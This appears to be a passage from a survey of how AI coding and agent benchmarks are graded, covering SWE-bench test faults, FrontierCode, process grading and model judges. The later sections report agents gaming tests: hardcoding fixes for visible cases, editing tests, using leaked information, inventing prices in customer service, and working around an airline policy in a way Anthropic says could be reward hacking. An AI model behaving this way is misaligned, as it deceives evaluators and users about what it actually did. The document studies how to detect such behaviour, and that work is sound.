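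Sharma and Chopra answer the objection by pointing out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone doesn't push scores close to zero. But finding a proof and keeping track of hundreds of pointer movements are difficult in different ways. Sharma and Chopra concede that they haven't shown the cause, and suggest an experiment in which researchers would vary how much of a small artificial language a model sees in training.

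A language's rarity also predicts scores poorly in the paper's own data. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

The other objection concerns the restrictive protocol, and the second study supports it strongly. GPT-5.4 took part in both:

| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4's best score in the first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
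|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The first study therefore didn't show that GPT-5.4 lacked the reasoning for these problems. It went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them, and the difficulty seems to have been producing long runs of invisible characters, which a short script does reliably. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems as an agent, compared with 5 in the first study, so the longer sessions and free local testing must have helped too.

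The human evidence for EsoLang-Bench supports the same conclusion. One author wrote reference solutions for most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, and could presumably test and revise for as long as necessary, like the agents in the second study. Nobody has shown that a good programmer could solve them in one attempt or in five.

A low score under a tight protocol is still useful if the model will work under the same limits. The first study's results are relevant to a company that wants a model to write an unusual configuration language in one pass, without running anything, but the company can't conclude from them that the model would fail if it had access to a shell.

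GPT-5.4's results on the two benchmarks also conflict. It scored 99.7% as an agent in rare languages and 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, although both tests are meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. The difference could come from the missing instructions, the deleted reasoning or the lack of a shell. Whatever the cause, handling out-of-distribution tasks isn't a single skill that one score could measure.

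### Does a Python generator evade the test?

The agents arguably changed the test from programming in an unfamiliar language to programming in Python, which they know extremely well. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed most of the problems.

On the other hand, an agent can write a working generator only if it understands the target language. It has to know how Brainfuck's loops and cells behave, write Python that follows those rules, and find its mistakes by running the output. Human engineers do the same when they write a compiler, which translates a convenient language into one that a machine can run. The rules allowed generators, and the generated programs passed hidden tests by working correctly. In the helper-library experiment, agents that received the idea in writing still couldn't carry it out, which also suggests that building such tools is a real skill.

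The generators are better read as evidence that the agent can get work done in an unfamiliar language, which is what most users want from it. They are poor evidence that it can keep track of a long program in unfamiliar notation without tools. An evaluator who cares about both skills can report GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results with generators (79) and without them (29). However, banning generators makes little sense for Whitespace. Sharma and colleagues say that its programs practically require a script, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them.

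The main lesson for designers is that a strange notation gives little protection when the underlying problem is familiar. Once an agent has a translator for Brainfuck, it can sort a list in Brainfuck by writing the sort in a language it knows. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reduce to familiar code because the agent must first discover the rules, but GPT-6 Astra did this too. In one separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze-like game, added programs for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. When it had no shell, it invented its own shorthand for objects, positions and plans.

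With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain by blind trial and error. Training on many similar games could explain part of this result. The ARC Prize paper warned of this possibility, and outsiders can't check it. Marcus (2026), a long-time critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings but says nobody knows how robust this ability is. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

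Hume's puzzles may have a similar weakness. An agent that can't find a clever short program by reasoning could write a Python script that tries every short program and keeps the smallest valid one. If each line of a solution could be one of 20 instructions, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-line programs, which a computer can test quickly. With ten lines there are about 10 trillion, and the script would need a way to skip most of them. Hume hasn't published the instruction set, so outsiders can't tell whether such a search is feasible. A designer can check this before using a puzzle by asking a strong model to write the search script as well as to solve the puzzle.

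## Tests that fail right answers and pass wrong ones

EsoLang-Bench can grade a program by comparing its output with the one correct answer. But a bug usually has many correct fixes, and most benchmarks of real bugs grade every fix with tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix. These tests can reject a right solution (a false failure) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). Both happen even when the model isn't trying to game the evaluation.

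### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug report and the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own code change, called a patch. The patch must pass all the tests in two sets, which the agent doesn't see. The *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code, check whether the patch fixed the bug, and the *pass-to-pass* tests check whether it broke something else.

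Most of the fail-to-pass tests come from the original pull request. Their author knew which function names, error messages and return values the fix used, but the agent has only the report. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. A date field crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year, and the person who reported it asked for the crash to be fixed. The test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

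### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of such tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. It later went back to 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

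| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. According to the report, the diagrams should use Python's type hints. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that draws correct diagrams but has no function of that name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

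An example of wide tests comes from the maths library SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only the missing zero, so models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

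The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected for its audit. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, while Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's selection could have missed faulty tasks. Auditing the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject right answers, but it will mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones, because models pass those tasks.

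### Strict tests across the whole benchmark

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks. Each model judged whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the project but hadn't seen the tests or the original fix. They counted a task as too strict only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already labelled, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

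It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. The top 30 agents on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. That difference alone doesn't show the agents' patches were right, since the flagged tasks could be harder.

Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some probably passed because the new tests were too weak, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model was made to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged. Their estimate that each top agent should be credited with another 33 to 60 solved tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, is therefore probably somewhat high.

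A strict test also doesn't always cause a false failure. Four of the tasks labelled as good have tests that require an arbitrary choice, such as a fixed order for a list. The method flagged them for this, but nearly all of the top agents passed them. The agents may have made the expected choice because it was the natural one or because they had memorized it.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for tests that pass wrong answers. They first wrote tests for lines of code relevant to the fix that the existing tests never ran. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests, and added tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

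The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Earlier studies had found lower rates of wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect, and another in which 12.75% of an agent's 251 patches were incorrect but passed.

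Some of the difference may depend on what counts as wrong. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped the conversion. They work when the password is already text, but fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The patches do have a bug, but if the task never mentions numeric passwords, the new test may be as strict as the ones Aggarwal and Hu criticize. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on details of the original fix, and by having three models vote on whether a patch really behaved differently.

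Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Agents scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro at the time, but Yu and colleagues could strengthen its tests about as often as those for easier tasks.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let s be the true rate, meaning the share of trials that really solve the task. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts and b the share of right solutions that it rejects. Then

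observed pass rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

The first term counts the right solutions that pass and the second counts the wrong ones that pass. With a = 5% and b = 20%:

| True rate | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 64% | 1% | 65% |
| 60% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A perfect model would score 80%, so scores that stop rising there may reflect the limit of the grader rather than of the models. The errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Rearranging the formula gives a + s(1 − a − b), so every true difference is multiplied by 1 − a − b, here 0.75, and a true lead of 20 points is measured as 15. Running more trials doesn't help, because a test that requires the name `get_annotation` will reject a correct solution that uses another name every time.

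Because a and b vary between models, they can distort the ranking as well as the scores. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by only 12, which reversed their order. A model that has memorized the original fix also has a lower b than one that works out its own.

The two errors can cancel out. If the true success rate is 80%, and the grader passes 40% of wrong answers (a) and fails 10% of right ones (b), the observed rate is also 80%, although the grader gets 16% of the trials wrong. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the individual grades are right.

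### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit, in which it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro are longer and often state the names and messages that the tests need, which should have prevented failures like the one in pylint, but didn't prevent enough of them. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, five for each task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

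The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every right answer, a model without inside knowledge couldn't score above 70%, so broken tasks aren't necessarily impossible to pass. Some are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little. On other tasks, a model may guess or remember the detail that the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public tasks for strict tests alone, but they rated more than half of these as only mildly strict.

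Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had already audited SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. It put false passes at 8.5% and false failures at 24%. If these are shares of all trials, the grader was wrong about a third of the time, and a model with an observed score of 50% actually solved 65.5%. If they are shares of wrong and right solutions respectively, as in the formula above, that model solved about 61.5%. The audit supported the case for Datacurve's own benchmark, and a language model decided which patches were right.

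A model judge's disagreement with the tests is weak evidence against the tests. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* examines 152 patches that failed SWE-bench Pro's tests but got a higher score from the company's model judge than the average passing patch did. Only 23% were valid solutions with a different design. Another 47% had the right idea but failed because of an error such as a broken import, and the judge was wrong about roughly a fifth. Faros sells this kind of grading, so it had little reason to exaggerate its judge's errors.

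DeepSWE is designed to avoid both the leaked answers and the borrowed tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks written from scratch across 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. A person writes the grading program for each task, which checks what the software does instead of how the agent built it. Such a grader would test pylint's diagrams and ignore the function names. The design is sound, but Epoch AI takes its DeepSWE results from the public leaderboard and describes the graders without auditing them. A hand-written test can still miss a bug or require an arbitrary output.

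### Repairing a grader after strong models arrive

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hard version rose from 42% to 95%. Most of the rise came from a change of scaffold, although Anthropic mentions it as a warning about faulty graders. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that switching from the benchmark's standard scaffold to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Corrections to the grading added the other 17 points.

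Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold, so Claude Code wasn't better for every model. The benchmark's developers suspect that the 4.5 models work unusually well with Claude Code, or that the standard scaffold's detailed instructions had begun to hold stronger models back.

One grading fault came from an attempt to be lenient. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run. The range is wider when the three results differ more. If the code gives the same number every time, the range has zero width, and the grader marks any rounded answer wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

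Other tasks were ambiguous, and Opus 4.5 had used valid methods that the developers hadn't expected. In all, they changed eight grades by hand and removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%, because a rounding rule determines the result only when an agent gets nearly everything else right.

The repaired score isn't comparable with the others on the leaderboard. *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a manually validated figure only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Rechecking one model's failures can only raise its score, and it doesn't correct that model's false passes or other models' false failures. A fair repair changes the grader and regrades every stored trial from every model.

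Grading faults can also favour the wrong behaviour. Anthropic reports that in several tasks in METR's time-horizon measurements, agents were told to optimize until they reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. An agent told to reach 90 would fail if it stopped at exactly 90. Claude models lost points for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal and kept going did better.

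Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. Evaluators also have to rerun these solutions from time to time, because a task can break after it has been checked. CORE-Bench's developers had run every task before the dataset disappeared. A reference solution doesn't catch overly strict tests, which SWE-bench has even though every task's reference solution passes. To catch them, evaluators need a second correct solution that is as different from the first as possible.

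### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can fix the bug, pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time.

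METR therefore divided its results by that 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so those patches were false passes in the ordinary sense. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Both kinds of rejection matter to a company that wants to know how much review work an agent will leave for its engineers.

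METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may differ for current models. The maintainers also worked without the project's usual automated checks, which probably made their decisions less reliable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

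The study appears to conflict with the evidence on strict tests. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the grader, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 18%, and it covers only three projects. The maintainers also required more than a fix for the bug, so they could have rejected some patches for other reasons even though strict tests had been wrong to fail them.

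### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria, including blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the patch. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. If it meets every blocker, it gets a weighted share of the points for everything on the list.

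Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and several other graders deal with the rest:

- The harness runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. Otherwise they can't be testing the fix.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines that a patch may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model reviews style and design against written criteria.
- Where solutions can differ a lot, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, and the harness then runs them normally.

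The last of these could let a correct pylint patch pass even if it has no `get_annotation`. But a model that adapts a test can weaken it by accident.

Task writers have to test their own graders for both kinds of error. They write a lazy or wrong solution and try to get it accepted, then write a correct solution unlike the reference and check that it passes. They also write four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores spread out as intended.

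Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a reported bug also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

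These percentages aren't the share of patches a maintainer would accept. If half of a model's trials met all the blockers and earned 91% of the points, its score would be 45.5%.

FrontierCode 2.0 separates models that tests of function alone hardly distinguish. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the company's own model, SWE-2, trails GPT-6 Astra by 1.1 points on DeepSWE and by 18.9 points on FrontierCode 2.0. The extra quality criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 may explain the wider gap, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks.

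Thoroughness criteria resemble the wide tests that OpenAI counted as a fault, since both check things that the task description leaves out. The difference is whether a careful engineer could have inferred them. An agent can find the same bug in neighbouring code by reading it, but it can't infer from the code that a future test will import `get_annotation`. SymPy's two extra bugs fall in between, because an agent that tested the function widely might have found them.

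One of FrontierCode's own examples is also debatable. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the patch scores zero because it misses a blocker. Lu and colleagues point out that the message would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its text. That is a good reason to request a change in a review, but less obviously a reason to give the patch the same score as one that doesn't work. METR's 68% suggests that maintainers often disagree about such decisions.

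Outsiders can't check how common these cases are, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. Its main accuracy claim also appears in two versions, one that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-pass rate than SWE-bench Pro, and another that it makes 81% fewer grading errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Cognition also ranks SWE-2, a model it sells, although SWE-2 fell from third place on FrontierCode 1.1 to sixth on 2.0 among the eight models Cognition compared. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models tested on version 1.1 ran in different scaffolds, so a small gap between two of them may come from the software around the model.

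## Grading the process as well as the result

Better tests and maintainers' reviews still assess only the code that an agent leaves behind. Evaluators can also use the transcript, which shows how the agent produced that code. People often confuse four practices that go beyond a single pass-or-fail result: requiring fixed steps, giving credit for completed parts, scoring the transcript against a rubric, and reading transcripts to check the grader. These practices solve different problems, and some don't catch cheating at all.

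### One bug, two agents

Suppose the login-bug task has four tests, which try to log in to alice's account with a blank password and with no password at all, each through the website and the mobile app. One agent has seen the tests and protects only alice's account, so it passes all four. Another agent finds the faulty check and repairs it for every account, but it overlooks the case where the mobile app sends no password, so it passes three.

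| Practice | Agent that protects only alice | Agent that overlooks one case |
|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | Pass | Fail |
| Required steps: read the login code, edit a file, run the tests | Pass | Pass |
| Credit for each test | 100% | 75% |
| Rubric item: "the repair covers every account" | Fail | Pass |
| Reading transcripts | The evaluator adds a test with another account | The evaluator checks whether the task mentioned the mobile app |

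The required steps come from Anthropic's version of this task, and an agent can complete all of them and still cheat. Partial credit separates the second agent from one that achieved nothing, but the cheating agent still ranks first. Partial credit should count only the tests that failed before the repair. If it also counted ten tests that already passed, an agent that changed nothing would score 10 out of 14, or 71%.

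Only the rubric and the reader detect that the first repair is fake. The rubric needs a judge for every trial, but the reader can fix the grader for all later trials by adding one test.

### Lucky passes and near misses

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to measure how often coding agents pass a task through a poor process. They collected 2,614 transcripts from eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and kept the 47 tasks that had at least five passing transcripts. For each task, they merged passing transcripts into a tree, where shared early steps form the trunk and different successful approaches branch off. They then scored every transcript on how well it matched a tree built from other transcripts, and on whether the agent explored, edited and checked in a sensible order.

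Sahoo and colleagues call 122 of the 1,136 passing transcripts (10.7%) Lucky Passes because they scored so low on process quality. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third by pass rate but sixth by process quality.

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 34.4% |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 33.6% |
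| Short fix that the agent never checked | 15.6% |
| Unusual but valid approach | 12.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 4.1% |

Only the partial fixes are clearly undeserved passes, and they make up 3.6% of all passes. In the other cases the code may be good. Repeated attempts matter to a company whose tests are slow or whose agent can take irreversible actions, but they don't show that the agent failed the task. The valid approaches shouldn't be on the list. The 10.7% also depends on a cutoff that Sahoo and colleagues took from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing transcripts, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a pass whose transcript scores like a failure.

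By the same scores, about 55% of the failing transcripts stayed fairly close to a known successful approach, and the rest strayed further. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that roughly half of failures are recoverable, though they didn't test whether a hint or another attempt would have made those runs succeed.

### Successes that broke the rules

In customer service, the procedure is often part of the job. τ-bench mostly checks the final state of a database, so an agent can pass after telling the customer something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge transcripts from three models on six conditions. These included whether the agent obeyed the company's policy, described the policy correctly and reported data accurately. Their stricter score counts a success only if the agent met all six. In the retail tasks, it changed the results as follows:

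| Model | Original success rate | Success rate with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Across retail and airline tasks, between 27% and 78% of a model's successes broke at least one condition. Some violations were serious, such as when Mistral's model invented prices and confirmation numbers. A customer who is told the wrong refund amount has received bad service even if the database is correct, so a more complete check of the outcome would also have caught some of these cases.

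Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each model. This is good evidence that the judge rarely raised false alarms. It doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, because the judge had flagged all 131 cases. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own transcripts along with those of its competitors.

A violation can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 transcripts in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). The most common violation in the model's transcripts was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In another case, the agent correctly worked out that $248 + $259 = $507 but didn't use the required calculator, which few customers would mind.

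### Required steps and the flight booking

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer didn't foresee, and a fixed list of steps would count those approaches as failures. It recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) illustrates the problem. The benchmark reasonably flags an agent that deletes files or changes the system without being asked, but it also flags one that doesn't read every file on a predefined list or that unnecessarily reads files outside it. On the code-writing tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 broke this reading rule in 23% of trials but failed the task's objective in only 1%. Either the agent often skipped reading that turned out not to matter, or the list was a poor guide to what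 it needed.

The best-known example of a grader failing an unforeseen solution comes from τ²-bench. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline customer who wants to move a flight by two days but has a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow passengers to change. The benchmark's expected response is a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights, so it planned to upgrade the ticket and then move the flight. This cost the customer more but solved the problem, and the benchmark scored it as a failure.

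The announcement calls the solution legitimate but adds that getting around a restriction this way could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic told the model that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route. Anthropic recommends against using the airline tasks to compare models.

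Whether Opus 4.5 found a better answer or a loophole therefore depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy didn't make clear. The example is also weaker evidence against step checks than it seems, because the benchmark went wrong by accepting only one outcome, as strict tests do when they accept only one fix, rather than by requiring a sequence of steps.

Some steps are worth checking. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, the agent must verify the customer's identity, and an agent that skips this has failed even if the money reaches the right person. It makes sense to require a step if skipping it would be wrong in itself, which usually isn't true of opening a certain file before fixing a bug. A designer can also set up the task so that a useful step improves the result, as Hume did by leaving debugging tools out of the puzzle test.

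### Partial credit in PaperBench

Partial credit matters most on long tasks, where a single pass-or-fail grade would give almost every agent zero. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which the agent doesn't see. The rubrics contain 8,316 individual requirements in total.

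Each rubric is a tree. The top is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's contributions and their parts, and every leaf is one requirement that the judge marks as met (1) or unmet (0). A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where s is the score of each part and w is its importance. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1. The main one has three equally weighted leaves, which ask whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether its result matches the paper. If the agent meets the first two, that contribution scores 67%. If it never starts on the other contribution, the total is (3 × 67% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 50%, although the agent hasn't reproduced a single result.

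This happens to some extent in practice. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only whether the code looks correct, but 24.4% on the full version with the same scaffold. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1.

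Newer benchmarks report partial and complete success separately. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 93 tasks from 12 research areas. In October, the best agent had a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. A reader who saw only the 59% might think the agent could handle most of this work. *PRBench* (2026), which covers physics papers, counts a run as successful only if it scores above 0.9 on each of four dimensions. One of these, understanding the method, has a weight of just 0.05, so an agent that scores 0.5 on it and is perfect elsewhere gets a weighted total of 0.975 but still doesn't succeed.

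Rubrics also need evidence an agent can't produce just by writing it down. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric for the final write-up can't catch a made-up number, because the made-up number satisfies the rubric. PaperBench reduces this risk by copying the agent's code to a fresh machine and running it there before grading.

### How well the PaperBench judge agreed with people

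An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, so a language model does it. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each requirement separately, using the ten files it ranked most relevant. Starace and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on attempts at five papers.

They report the result as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. Then

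F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge had an average F1 of 0.83 across the papers and an accuracy of 83%, and it cost about $66 per attempt. Using o1 as the judge raised F1 only to 0.84 and cost $830.

An accuracy of 83% means about one verdict in six is wrong. Like faulty tests, these errors can shrink the differences between attempts' scores, and averaging over hundreds of requirements doesn't necessarily correct this. The judge must have been stricter with very weak attempts, though. If it had wrongly accepted 17% of unmet requirements, even an attempt that met none would have scored about 17%, but several models scored below 5%.

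### Can a model judge spot a cheat?

Marking a requirement as met is easier than noticing that an agent has cheated. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 had no cheating. The rest covered 54 kinds of cheating, such as editing tests or writing code for specific test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts and three engineers reviewed them.

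The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare. Deshpande and colleagues define this score as macro F1, the average of the F1 for cheating transcripts and the F1 for clean ones, though they sometimes describe the 63% as the share of cheats detected. With about equal numbers of each, a coin flip would score about 50%. A judge that flags almost nothing can score lower than that, even if its few flags are correct. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged no clean transcripts in the single-transcript test but had extremely poor recall.

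The judges often missed a cheat because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. They were much better at spotting mechanical cheats, such as changing tests, than ones that depended on context, such as misusing leaked information.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reported far better results from its judges. It gave agents 154 hard contest problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. The judges saw only the problem and the final program, not the transcript. Among 308 programs from two agents, 12 contained confirmed cheating. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly identified three others as cheating. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test. People checked the flagged programs but only some of the others, so the judge may have missed more.

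The difference in error rates is plausible given the material. Contest programs are short, so a list of hardcoded answers is easy to spot. The transcripts in the other study averaged 26 messages and were generated from instructions to include subtle cheats. Neither error rate can safely be assumed to hold for a new benchmark.

When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, which found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 trials and measured a judge that missed 16.7% of cheats and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest trials. At those rates, the judge would catch 15 of the 18 cheats and wrongly flag about 35 of the 771 honest trials. About 70% of its flags would be wrong, so an evaluator shouldn't turn flagged passes into failures until someone has read them.

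### Calibrating a judge

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion instead of one judge for everything. For the login bug, one judge would decide whether the fix covers every account and another whether the code is readable. The evaluator can then see which judge is unreliable, and readable code is less likely to get credit for a fix it doesn't contain. The criteria also have to be specific enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently.

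Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason. A person should review these cases, and the evaluator should report how many there were. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take planted shortcuts, compared two model judges with 31 human annotations, but left out the cases where a person or a judge was unsure. Each judge matched people on 19 of the remaining 25, but that 76% agreement rate doesn't cover the less clear cases.

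The comparison with experts is the essential part, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. BaitBench's judges gave the same verdict on 93.6% of all runs. Researchers often correct such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the two model judges' 93.6% agreement gives a chance-corrected score of (0.936 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.872, the value the paper reports. Yet on 23 annotated cases where the judges agreed, they matched the human verdict on only 18. The annotated sample was deliberately weighted toward difficult cases, so the judges probably matched human verdicts more often overall, but high agreement between models doesn't replace human grades.

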